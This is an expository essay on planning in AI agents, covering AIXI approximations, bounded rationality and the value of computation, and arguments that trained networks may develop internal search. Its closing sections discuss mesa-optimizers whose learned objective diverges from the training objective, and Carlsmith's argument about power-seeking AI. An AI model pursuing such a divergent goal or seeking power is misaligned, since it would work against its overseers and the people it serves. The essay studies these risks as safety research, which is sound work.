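Veness and colleagues built a version of AIXI, called MC-AIXI-CTW, that runs on an ordinary workstation. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, using a form of Kocsis and Szepesvári's rule to choose which moves to explore. It learns using only hypotheses that predict the next bit of input from a limited number of recent bits, between 32 and 96 in the experiments. Each hypothesis is a tree of conditions on those bits, and simpler trees have more weight. Context tree weighting averages over all of these trees exactly, in time proportional to their depth.

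The researchers tested the agent on nine tasks without giving it the rules. The tasks included mazes in which different places look the same, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, and a poker game with three cards. In Tiger, the agent chooses between two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger, and can accept a penalty to listen for the tiger first. With enough experience and search, the agent came close to optimal play on the eight smaller tasks. Tiger took 25,000 cycles of experience and about eleven seconds of search per decision, while the poker game took five million cycles but only a tenth of a second per decision.

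The ninth task was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors.

Veness and colleagues also tested how much the planning contributed by replacing the tree search with a simpler method, which tries each possible next action, continues with random actions and averages the results. With the same number of simulations, this method did about as well as the tree search on most of the eight smaller tasks. They suggest that an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead in these tasks.

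Extended Tiger was the clear exception. In this task the agent starts in a chair, can hear the tiger only while sitting, and has to stand up before it can open a door. Tree search averaged 3.97 per cycle, while the simpler method averaged -0.97. Listening gives a reward of -1, so the simpler agent did about as well as one that sat and listened forever. This fits how it evaluated actions, which was to assume that the agent would act at random afterwards. An agent that acts at random after standing up will often open the tiger's door, so standing up looks like a mistake, even though it is worthwhile when the later actions are well chosen.

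MC-AIXI-CTW is a much more limited agent than AIXI. Veness and colleagues say that it couldn't realistically cope with images or sound, because its trees would need too much experience to predict them. Its horizon is also too short to show the full benefit of exploring, so they made it sometimes take random actions. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a predictor on the actions the search had chosen and used it in place of random actions in the simulations. The agent then performed better in a small maze. This is a form of amortization, since the results of earlier searches made later ones more effective.

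### Predicting one's own actions

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, takes this idea much further. It keeps one weighted set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. For each possible next action, it estimates the total reward from taking that action and then behaving as it predicts it will. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. A driver using this method would compare the roads at the next junction, assuming he would drive the rest of the way as usual. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning may work similarly, because people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

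AIXI looks for the best action at every future step. Self-AIXI does so only at the current step, and for later steps it needs only the average result of following a predicted policy. An agent can estimate that average by sampling, and if the total reward has a fixed upper limit, the number of samples doesn't have to grow with the horizon. Kearns, Mansour and Ng proved that, in the worst case, finding the best action at every step does require more samples as the horizon grows.

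Self-AIXI can still improve over time. If its predictions are accurate, each choice is at least as good as what it would otherwise have done. It then learns to predict this better behaviour and can improve on it again. Catt and colleagues argued that in the long run it does as well as AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) stresses that this depends on a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's actual policy has to be among its hypotheses about itself. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) points out that the agent also has to explore enough to learn an accurate model.

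The first condition is hard to meet because it is circular. The agent's policy depends on its predictions, which have to cover that same policy. Both *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* solve this with reflective oracles. These are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle, and answer randomly when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) had already constructed a limit-computable set of hypotheses that satisfies the condition. The circularity therefore doesn't rule out such an agent, but the solution is far from practical.

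Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, report that the original proof for Self-AIXI made unjustified assumptions. They give a new proof for a version that acts at random a small, fixed proportion of the time. Under the grain-of-truth assumption, the value of its policy eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible, and the margin depends on how often it acts at random.

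Kim and Lee also removed the model of the environment. For each possible action, their agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward over the next several steps directly from its history and that action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally a random one. It never simulates a future, but they proved that in the long run it too comes within any chosen margin of the best possible value, again given a grain of truth.

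This result weakens the claim that ideal intelligence requires exhaustive planning. In the long run, two agents that don't search through their future actions can do almost as well as any agent could. However, the proofs don't limit how long either agent takes to reach that level or how many mistakes it makes before then.

AIQI can also fail when it learns from behaviour other than its own, a weakness that a planner avoids. Suppose it learns from another agent's records of a game with rounds of ten moves. Pressing the first button ten times earns 1, starting with any other button earns 0.2, and starting with the first button but later pressing another earns nothing. After starting with the first button, the other agent completes all ten presses only 10% of the time. AIQI learns that starting with the first button earns 0.1 on average, so it usually starts with another. An agent with a model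 of the game could work out that ten presses of the first button earn 1. Kim and Lee use a game of this kind to prove that AIQI can fail in this way, while AIXI succeeds whenever any policy can.

### Whether an ideal that nobody can run is useful

AIXI may not be the right ideal even for an agent with unlimited computation. A program's length depends on the programming language, and AIXI's definition allows a wide choice of languages. In some of them, the shortest programs might describe worlds where departing from a certain routine leads to disaster. AIXI could then follow that routine forever and never discover that the danger isn't real. Leike shows that a bad choice of prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and concludes that Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is entirely subjective.

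Leike also weakens another argument for AIXI, that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. When the environments include all computable ones, the same is true of every policy, because for any policy some environment rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes everything else.

AIXI can also stop exploring too soon. Kim and Lee cite a proof that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee that its long-run value will fall short of the best possible value by no more than a quarter of the maximum reward. Their agents avoid this problem by continuing to act at random some of the time.

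A more general objection is that we can learn little about real agents from an ideal that nobody can run. People and computer programs have to decide with limited time and memory, and much of what they do may be a response to those limits. For example, calling both a chess program and a habit "approximations to AIXI" doesn't explain why the program searches and the habit doesn't.

Veness and colleagues reply that AIXI is a definition of optimal behaviour, not a method. They compare it to the minimax principle in decision theory, which defines the best choice against the worst case whether or not anyone can calculate it. Schmidhuber likewise says the universal approach is infeasible in practice but a yardstick for future work. MC-AIXI-CTW gives this reply some support, because its designers started from AIXI's rule and replaced each part with a feasible substitute.

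As a standard, though, AIXI measures only the reward an agent earns, not the computation it uses. Kim and Lee compared a version of AIQI, which doesn't plan, with MC-AIXI-CTW on three of the earlier tasks: the three-card poker game, a small grid, and rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent. AIQI earned more reward in the same amount of clock time on all three. To keep the running time manageable, Kim and Lee had limited MC-AIXI-CTW's search, to only 40 simulations per move on the grid, and they note that it can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. With unlimited computation, the planner is at least as good on these tasks, but AIQI is better if both agents have an hour on the same computer.

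## Bounded rationality and the choice of how much to compute

Theorists of bounded rationality judge an agent with limited computation by both the reward it earns and the computation it uses. In their view, planning is rational when the improvement in the decision outweighs the time and computation it takes, and a heuristic is rational otherwise. For example, it can be sensible for a driver with a free afternoon to compare a dozen routes and for an ambulance driver on a call to take the usual one.

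### Stopping at a good enough option

Traditional economic theory assumed that a decision maker knows the options, attaches a value to every outcome and calculates the best option. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) argued that there was no evidence that people can or do perform such calculations in complex choices. He proposed treating limits on computation as part of the decision problem, much as an animal's top speed limits the actions open to it. The term "bounded rationality" first appeared two years later in his book *Models of Man*, according to Competition Policy International.

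Simon's decision maker sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it, a strategy now known as satisficing. Simon tried a similar approach on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player can go in about 10^24 ways. Simon needed to examine fewer than 100 of these sequences because he looked for a move that led to a clearly won position instead of the best move.

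The result depends on where the agent sets the level. Suppose a homeowner receives one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to be $100,000, $120,000 or $140,000, and must sell by the third day. On the last day she has to accept any offer, which brings $120,000 on average, so on the second day she should refuse $100,000. If she refuses the first day's offer, she can therefore expect about $126,700 on average, so on the first day she should accept only $140,000.

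Simon derived a general rule that the lowest price a seller should accept each day equals the sale price she can expect if she waits. But he pointed out that she needs far more information to set this price than to use it, because she must know the probability of every future offer. A seller without that information can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. More generally, Simon suggested that aspiration levels rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find.

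He also considered subtracting the cost of searching from the value of the result, which would define an optimal amount of search. He didn't adopt this as his general account because an agent usually doesn't know these costs. Later theorists took up the idea and looked for ways to estimate the costs.

### What another step of thinking is worth

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished "type I" rationality, maximizing expected utility (the average value of the outcomes to the agent), from "type II" rationality, which also accounts for the time and computation used in deliberating. To apply Good's idea, an agent needs the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision from a further step of thinking, minus a penalty for the time and computation that step uses. According to *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026), the value of computation extends the statistical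 principle that an observation's value depends on how much it improves the decision that follows. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied this principle to an agent's own computations in 1991.

Suppose option A is worth 10. Option B is worth 13 with probability 0.2 and 8 with probability 0.8, so the agent estimates B at 9. If it chooses now, it takes A and gets 10. If it first works out what B is worth, it gets 13 a fifth of the time and otherwise still takes A, for an average of 10.6. The average gain is 0.2 × 3, or 0.6, so the agent should do this only if the computation itself reduces its payoff by less than 0.6.

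The improvement comes entirely from the cases where the agent changes its choice. If B were worth 9.9 or 8.1 with equal probability, the estimate would still be 9, but A would be better either way, so finding out B's value would be worth nothing. If B were instead worth 19 with probability 0.2 and 6.5 with probability 0.8, the estimate would again be 9, but finding out would be worth 1.8.

An agent that could think for free would have no reason to stop. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler discusses the corresponding principle that free information can help a decision maker but never hurt, and that in apparent exceptions the information is not really free. Thinking is often not free because it takes time. In *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019) calculate the reward an agent forgoes by multiplying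 the time a step of thinking takes by the agent's average reward per unit of time. A driver who earns 12 units of reward an hour gives up 0.2 units by thinking for a minute. At that rate, finding out what B is worth makes sense if it takes less than three minutes.

Sezener and colleagues used this principle to decide how far the plan-until-habit model should plan before it relies on habitual values. For each partial plan, their agent calculates

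expected gain from one more step = E[max(new estimate, best estimate among the other plans)] − best estimate now

where E is the average over the new estimates that the extra step might produce. It extends the plan with the largest gain and stops to act when no gain exceeds the cost.

Suppose one plan's estimated value is 1 below the best, and one more step of planning would change that estimate by an amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The expected gain from that step is about 0.40. It falls to about 0.08 if the standard deviation is 1, and to about 0.004 if it is 0.5. Extending a plan also tends to gain less when the plan is already long, because the unreliable habitual values apply only to distant rewards, which count for less. If each step of delay reduces a reward by 10% and habitual values have a standard deviation of 10, they add an uncertainty of 8.1 after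 two steps of planning and 3.5 after ten.

In a simulation on a seven-by-seven grid, an agent with no experience extended its plans almost equally in all directions. An agent that had learned rough habitual values, from ten practice runs starting at each square, searched more towards the goal. These values acted as heuristics that helped it decide where planning was worthwhile. Sezener and colleagues report that the model also reproduces some patterns in how people and animals limit their planning, such as looking less far ahead under time pressure.

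### Deciding how long to think

Working out whether B is worth investigating also takes computation. If the agent first has to decide whether that calculation is worthwhile, it needs another calculation, and so on without end. This is the regress objection to weighing whether further thought is worthwhile.

Adding even one level of reasoning about what to compute takes a lot of computation. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe research that treats building a decision tree as a series of decisions. Each state is what the agent currently believes, and each action is either a computation or a decision to stop thinking. Solving this problem exactly can be harder than solving the original one. For example, a driver who could examine 244 million routes could examine them in a vastly larger number of different orders.

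One reply is to use an approximation so quick to compute that there is no need to ask whether it is worth calculating. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, made the single-step assumption, which evaluates each computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. They built a program for the board game Othello that always chose the search step with the highest estimated value. It soundly beat a program using alpha-beta search while examining significantly fewer positions, though both evaluated positions in the same way.

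Sezener and colleagues also make the single-step assumption, and they state that any such method must use less computation to decide whether to think than the thinking itself would use. Their agent can store the gains it has calculated and reuse them until the plan in question or the leading plans change. In the long run, the expected number of gains it has to recalculate at each step stops growing, even though the tree keeps growing.

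Russell and Wefald themselves call the single-step assumption untenable in general. Suppose a driver can take his usual route, worth 10, or a short cut with two level crossings, each equally likely to be open or closed. The short cut is worth 7 if both are closed, 9 if one is open and 11 if both are open, so he estimates it at 9. Finding the first crossing open raises the estimate to 10, which only matches the usual route, so on the single-step assumption checking either crossing is worth nothing. But a quarter of the time both are open and the short cut is better by 1, so checking both raises the expected value of the trip by 0.25. If each check reduces that value by 0.05, the driver should start checking, but he won't if he follows the single-step rule.

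Similar cases arise in tree search, where a step may be useful mainly because it makes further steps possible. An agent could consider groups of computations together, but deciding what to think about would then take more computation. Even an agent with an optimal rule for choosing computations may never stop and act, as a simple example in *Selecting Computations* (Hay and Russell, 2012) shows.

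Hay and Russell also question the usual rule for dividing simulations between moves in Monte Carlo tree search. That rule, from Kocsis and Szepesvári, is based on the theory of slot machines, in which a gambler loses money on every bad pull. A program that simulates a bad move loses only time, because only the move it finally plays counts. Once the best move is clear, simulating it further is a waste. Hay and Russell developed alternative rules based on how much each simulation is expected to improve the final choice, and these did better than slot-machine rules in one-off decisions and in Go.

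Another reply to the regress is to learn when to think. A driver may learn that checking the traffic report is useful on Friday afternoons and rarely at other times. Applying this rule takes almost no computation, and he doesn't have to calculate whether to apply it. This is amortization again, applied to the decision to plan. It stops the regress in practice, but the rule can fail in new situations, for example when roadworks make traffic worse on Tuesdays than on Fridays.

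### From the best action to the best program

A chess program that searched to the end of the game would always find the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long. Russell and Subramanian (1995) wrote in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that AI theory had mostly studied such systems, which eventually give the right answer.

Good's type II rationality takes the time spent deliberating into account, but Russell and Subramanian see a problem with this too, at least as they interpret it. Suppose a driver has one minute to study a map. The best use of that minute is to look straight at the best route and take it. But he can't know where to look until he has compared the routes. A standard that requires the best deliberation in each case may therefore be as impossible to meet as one that requires the best action.

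Russell and Subramanian's solution is to choose among programs, since those are what a designer controls. Let M be a machine, L the set of all programs that can run on it, and p(E) the probability that the agent will face environment E. The value of a program l is

V(l) = Σ p(E) × U(l, M, E)

where the sum covers all the environments and U(l, M, E) is the utility of what happens when M runs l in E. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program in L with the highest V.

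The definition has no separate penalty for computing time. If a chess program computes for too long, it loses on time, and U reflects the loss. A perfectly rational agent maximizes the same average, but over every conceivable way of responding to experience, including responses that no program on M could produce in time. Bounded optimality is always achievable in principle. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold about 2^67,000,000 different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results against human grandmasters under tournament rules.

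Whether the best program plans depends partly on how fast the machine is. Suppose a planner finds the right turn 99% of the time but takes four seconds, while a rule is right 90% of the time and takes a tenth of a second. If a right turn scores 1 and each second of delay subtracts 0.05, the planner averages 0.79 and the rule about 0.90. On a machine ten times as fast, the planner averages 0.97 and the rule still averages about 0.90.

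Judging programs rather than individual actions also changes what counts as a mistake. A driver who always turns left at the church will take the wrong route on a day when the bridge that way is closed. But if closures are rare and checking for them takes time on every trip, always turning left may still be part of the best program. Russell and Subramanian compare this shift to one in moral philosophy, from judging individual acts to judging general rules for acting.

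A limited agent's best behaviour can also differ in kind from that of an unlimited one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. If they play a known number of rounds, unlimited players defect in every round. In the last round they have no future cooperation to protect, so they defect, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that players that are simple machines with limited memory can settle into almost complete cooperation if their number of internal states grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds.

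### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian worked out the best program for a simulated mail sorter, which reads the handwritten postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. If the next letter arrives before the machine has acted, the two letters jam. The machine has a set of neural networks, of which the slower ones are more accurate. The best program runs some of them in a fixed order. When a signal indicates that the next letter is coming, the program sorts the current letter using the answer from the most accurate network that has finished, or sends it to a reject bin if none has.

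If the time between letters is fixed, the best program runs the single most accurate network that can finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second carries a fixed penalty, it runs the network with the highest accuracy after subtracting the time penalty. When the next letter may arrive at any moment, running several networks in turn can be better than running one.

In one example, three networks take two, five and seven seconds and are right 20%, 50% and 70% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next ten seconds. The slowest network finishes before the letter arrives only 30% of the time, so on its own it scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The middle one scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the fast network and then the middle one also scores 0.25, because it gives the fast answer half the time and the middle answer 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5).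 If the fast network were right 30% of the time, the pair would score 0.30, more than any single network.

Russell and Subramanian then simulated a letter sorter with 40 networks, whose running times ranged from one to 40 seconds. A one-second network was right 59% of the time and a three-second network 93%. The sorter did best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as the letters' arrival times became less predictable.

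The designer decides in advance how long this sorter computes, so the sorter spends no time on that decision, and no part of it plans. With forty networks to choose from, there are over a trillion possible sequences of increasing accuracy, but Russell and Subramanian's method finds the best one in roughly a million steps.

They also describe an agent that does well without knowing how long it will have. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. To finish a program designed for at least t seconds, it never needs more than 4t seconds in total. So on a machine four times as fast, its answer is always at least as good as that of a program designed for the actual deadline. This works if a signal tells the agent when to act. If no signal comes and an answer loses value steadily over time, the agent also needs a standard for when an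 answer is good enough, which is Simon's aspiration level.

### Explaining human thinking

Psychologists apply the same standard to people in resource-rational analysis, as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call it in a 2020 paper. As Kuperwajs and colleagues describe this approach, researchers consider which mental operations people can use and how much time and other resources these take, then derive the best behaviour under those limits. They can then compare that behaviour with what people do.

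In the model of Ho and colleagues, for example, the penalty for detailed plans also covers any planning the person will do later. Someone packing for a flight can then leave the walk from security to the gate out of her plan. She has to reach the gate to catch her flight, but she can plan the walk once she is at the airport.

The approach needs independent evidence about the costs, because a researcher who chose them after seeing the behaviour could make many strategies look optimal, including mistaken habits.

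### Whether anyone can find the best program

Das, a computer scientist who considers bounded optimality the right goal for agent design, raises two difficulties. Bounded optimality depends on the set of problems the agent expects to face, and how to choose that set isn't obvious. A mail sorter designed for six letters a minute may perform poorly in December, when more mail arrives. Even once the set is chosen, designing the best agent for it is intractable, so designers typically cannot produce an agent that is provably bounded-optimal. Russell and Subramanian likewise expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for larger classes of programs. They propose a weaker standard, which a program meets if some fixed increase in the machine's speed would make it at least as good as any other program, however complex the environment.

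The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues raise a related objection to psychological theories that rely on heuristics. If finding the best plan is intractable, no fast heuristic can find it in every case. Defenders of a theory that people choose the best plan therefore can't answer the charge of intractability by saying that people use fast heuristics. If people do use them, the theory is wrong about what people do, and its defenders still have to specify which cases people get right and show that those cases are tractable.

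Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that finding a good set of heuristics can itself be intractable. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten heuristics from 100 candidates, and how well one heuristic works may depend on which others are in the set. Evolution and learning face the same difficulty because they too have time to try only a limited number of combinations.

These results, like those for planning, concern the worst case, and learning does work in some cases. Russell and Subramanian proved this for agents like the mail sorter. If each learned network's accuracy is within one percentage point of the best possible for its running time, and each accuracy estimate is also within one point, the resulting program scores within three points of the best. The proof assumes that the rules are of types known to be learnable from a reasonable number of examples, and that future letters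 resemble those in training.

Evolution and learning can therefore produce good heuristics without producing the best ones. Some features of a habit or a trained network may result from the order in which it developed, so we can't assume that each feature uses computation efficiently. Russell and Subramanian expected learning to play a large part in discovering good programs and thought that the details might be "rather arcane". Training a neural network is one way to search for such a program. The network's design determines the machine that the program runs on, and the program that training finds may or may not plan.

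## The case that trained AI systems will plan internally

Training might produce a network that carries out searches of its own, even if its developers never intended it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They expected this mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so they offered theoretical arguments instead of examples.

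### Mesa-optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training fits this definition because it searches for weights that give a low error or a high reward. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that is itself an optimizer. A network that plans internally is a mesa-optimizer that searches through plans. The base objective is the standard training uses to select networks, and the mesa-objective is the standard the mesa-optimizer uses to select its outputs.

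Whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do this; its designer did. A network that recognises images accurately is also the result of a search but usually doesn't carry one out. However, TreeQN, a reinforcement learning system, has a tree search built into its network's computations, and Hubinger and colleagues think that a flexible enough network could learn something similar.

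They also loosely compare training to evolution, which selects organisms roughly by how well they pass on their genes. Plants pass on their genes using built-in heuristics. Humans can also search for plans, so they can do things that evolution never selected for, such as building computers.

### Too many situations to prepare for

One argument for expecting mesa-optimizers starts from the diversity of the situations a system faces:

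1. To do well in every situation, a system needs some minimum amount of optimization for each one.
2. Training spreads its optimization over all the situations, while a search at run time works only on the current one.
3. If there are enough situations, and they differ enough, training alone can't supply the minimum for each.
4. Training for good performance in such an environment therefore favours networks that search.

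Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so ten bits narrow a thousand policies down to about one. In their simplified model, the total optimization for each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x

where P is the number of bits that training supplies, which grows with the number of training steps, and N is the number of different situations. The network supplies x bits by searching at run time, and training uses up f(x) bits in building a network that can search that well. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning heuristics, with an equal share for each of the N situations. The model assumes that training arrives at the value of x that gives the highest total.

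Suppose training supplies P = 1,000 bits and building an x-bit search takes f(x) = x² bits, so a five-bit search takes 25 bits and a thirty-bit search takes 900. With ten situations, a network that uses only heuristics gets 1,000/10, or 100 bits in each. The best network also has a five-bit search and gets 975/10 + 5, or 102.5 bits. With 10,000 situations, heuristics alone supply 0.1 bits in each, which is hardly better than choosing at random. The best network then uses all 1,000 bits to build search, which gives it about 31.6 bits in every situation. With these figures, using all the bits for search is best whenever there are more than 63 situations.

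This result depends mainly on the assumption that each situation needs a completely distinct policy. If the 10,000 situations fall into ten groups and one policy works for each group, N is effectively ten, and search adds only 2.5 bits. A van with 10,000 possible destinations could be said to face 10,000 situations, but "drive towards the address" helps in nearly all of them. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague, because we can divide an environment into situations at several levels of detail.

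The model also assumes that f(x) doesn't depend on N. The justification given is that search works in much the same way everywhere. However, an efficient search needs good estimates and a good order for trying options, and these may take more training to learn in a more varied world.

A network can do only so much computation at run time, which limits x. If a forward pass had room for only three bits of search, the total for 10,000 situations would be about 3.1 instead of 31.6. The value of search also depends on f(x). If training had to use 500 bits before search helped at all, so that f(x) was 500 + x², search would be worthwhile only with about 45 situations or more.

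Even then, training might not find the search, because it usually proceeds by small improvements and half of a search procedure may be useless. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. Training can produce a mesa-optimizer only if there is a path to it along which performance improves at nearly every step.

Hubinger and colleagues expect the need for search to vary with the task. A few simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, so a network doesn't need to learn to search. Chess and Go have far more varied positions, and the best programs of 2019 relied on search code outside the network. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without such code would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

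### A short program in place of a long list

The compression argument has two premises. Training tends to find simpler networks when several perform equally well, and a search procedure can be much simpler to encode than the policy it produces. So when a task requires a complicated policy, training will tend to find a search procedure that generates the policy.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has to solve a single maze. Suppose the route includes 5,000 junctions with two options each. Listing the turns takes 5,000 bits, whereas a program that tries each passage and backs out of dead ends might take 2,000. If training favours the shorter program, a network that has seen only one maze could end up able to solve any maze. This argument, unlike the one from diversity, can therefore apply even when the training environment never changes. It requires the task to have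 some structure, though. Chess positions vary widely, but one strategy, a tree search guided by heuristics, works for all of them. If a network has to learn random labels for a set of pictures, no program is much shorter than a list of the labels.

Several features of training favour simplicity. Developers often penalize large weights or use the same weights in several parts of a network, and a network's size limits how much it can store. Networks also tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. But a function that is simple in this sense may not have a short description. In a comment on a 2022 essay about search, Ivan Vendrov objected that the usual penalty favours small weights, not short programs. He added that if training really favoured compact policies, researchers should be able to shrink the language model GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but that performance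 drops sharply after about a twofold reduction. Lucius Bushnaq replied that small weights and short descriptions may be closely related, though he only outlined the mathematics.

The second premise also has a gap, because simple rules can compress a policy too. Keeping one hand on the left-hand wall leads out of any maze whose walls are all connected, and this rule is shorter than a program that compares routes. A preference for short programs favours search only where no simple rule works well enough. Hubinger and colleagues also expect that penalizing a network's running time would favour stored heuristics over search.

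### One procedure for any goal

The alignment researcher John Wentworth extends the compression argument in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any of a wide range of problems or goals and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well at the goal. The central feature of this process is that it is retargetable, so it can work towards a different goal without any change to the procedure. The definition is broad, and researchers disagree about what should count as search.

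People seem to have this ability. Wentworth describes a colleague who, within a couple of years, had to build a prototype of an office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad in time for Christmas. He did many of these jobs only once, so he couldn't have learned a separate routine for each.

Wentworth's main argument is that search breaks problems into smaller problems, each with its own goal. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program looks for routes from Los Angeles to places in between, such as Sacramento or Portland. It can use the same path-finding procedure for each part, with different start and end points. A network would need less space to store one procedure that works for any goal than to store a separate procedure for every kind of subproblem. So if training favours compact networks and the problems are varied enough, it should favour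 a search that can accept any goal.

One objection is that efficient search needs heuristics, and heuristics are specialized. If each new goal required new heuristics, a general search procedure would save little. Wentworth replies that an agent can generate heuristics by relaxing a problem, and that heuristics usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with a full calendar should find a free time slot first, whether she is planning a shopping trip, a workout or a holiday. Straight-line distance is useful for planning road trips to almost any city. Many constraints, such as the laws of physics and a shortage of time or money, stay the same when the goal changes, so heuristics based on them remain useful.

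These examples show that some heuristics work for many goals, but they don't show how many of the heuristics in a highly trained system are like this. A chess program's estimate of who is winning, for example, would be little help if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible.

Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Wentworth's essay, added that the world also creates pressure towards general search. Agents often face problems so new that they can't have memorized even a roughly correct response. If failure is fatal, only agents that can work out a new solution survive. Wentworth agreed that his argument had left this out.

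The argument about generating heuristics made Vendrov considerably more confident that training would produce search. But he thinks that breaking problems into subproblems favours general search only in recurrent networks, which run the same weights repeatedly. Most language models are transformers, whose layers run one after another in a forward pass, each with its own weights. A search that called itself three times within one forward pass would therefore need three copies of the procedure, which would use up much of the space that a single procedure was supposed to save. Hubinger and colleagues likewise expect networks that can store and recall intermediate results to be more likely to search. A language model can store and recall such results in its written reasoning, but searching that way would not be internal planning.

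Hubinger and colleagues suggest that learning from people could also lead to search. People plan, so a network that predicts their actions may have to represent how they choose between options, and it could then use the same process to make its own decisions. The argument applies to any system that learns from human text. Still, people often act on habit, and a network may be able to predict many of their plans from familiar patterns without making the plans itself.

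### Agents that must have a model

These arguments concern networks that search. To plan, such a network would also need a model of its world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned such a model.

A goal in their theorem is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate. If an action leads from one state to another with probability p, it is then possible to estimate p from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

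√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If p is 50% and the failure rate is 10%, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points at a depth of 101 and 0.75 points at a depth of 10,001. An agent that can reach longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model.

The proof gives the agent choices between two goals. Suppose the agent is a van that gets through a certain short cut with some unknown probability. It is told to do one of two things: flash its lights and then get through on at most 60 of its next 100 attempts, or sound its horn and then get through on more than 60. A capable agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, so if the van sounds its horn, it probably gets through more than 60% of the time. A researcher can raise the number until the van flashes its lights instead. If it switches at about 70, the probability is about 70%.

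The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, acts predictably and can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act partly at random, although the estimates are less accurate for the latter. The paper also shows that a much smaller range of goals is enough.

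To test what happens when agents fail completely at some goals, as real ones do, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed in this way, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment from an agent that did well on average. They also proved that an agent with goals only one step ahead needs no such model, since even perfect choices for those goals reveal nothing definite about how likely each action is to lead to each state.

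As Richens and colleagues point out, their theorem shows that the agent's policy contains a model of its environment, but doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. Similarly, if a driver has memorised every route in a city, an observer could work out the street map from the driver's turns, even though the driver only has to recall the routes.

The theorem supports internal planning more strongly when combined with the compression argument. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no network could store a separate answer for each. A network would have to work out its answers from something more compact. It could do this by planning with a model or by applying heuristics to the information in the model.

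### What depends on the answer

Hubinger and colleagues are concerned that a network's mesa-objective may differ from the base objective. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. It could learn to look for doors or for red things and earn the same rewards either way. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that looks for red things would plan a good route to the wrong place. An agent with only heuristics suited to the old mazes might get lost instead. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment problem" for the task of making the two objectives match.

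Internal search might also make this problem easier to solve. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth suggests that researchers could find the search procedure inside a network and the network's own representation of the goal they want, then set the search to that goal. They would have to change only the overall goal and let the search keep using different goals for its subproblems. This would eliminate the inner alignment problem, though somebody would still have to choose a suitable goal. Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. It also won't work if the network has no such search.

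Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on whether power-seeking AI threatens humanity, also thinks it matters whether AI systems plan. His main argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals have reason to seek them. In the discussion under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith and a reviewer named Ben discuss what kind of planning this argument requires.

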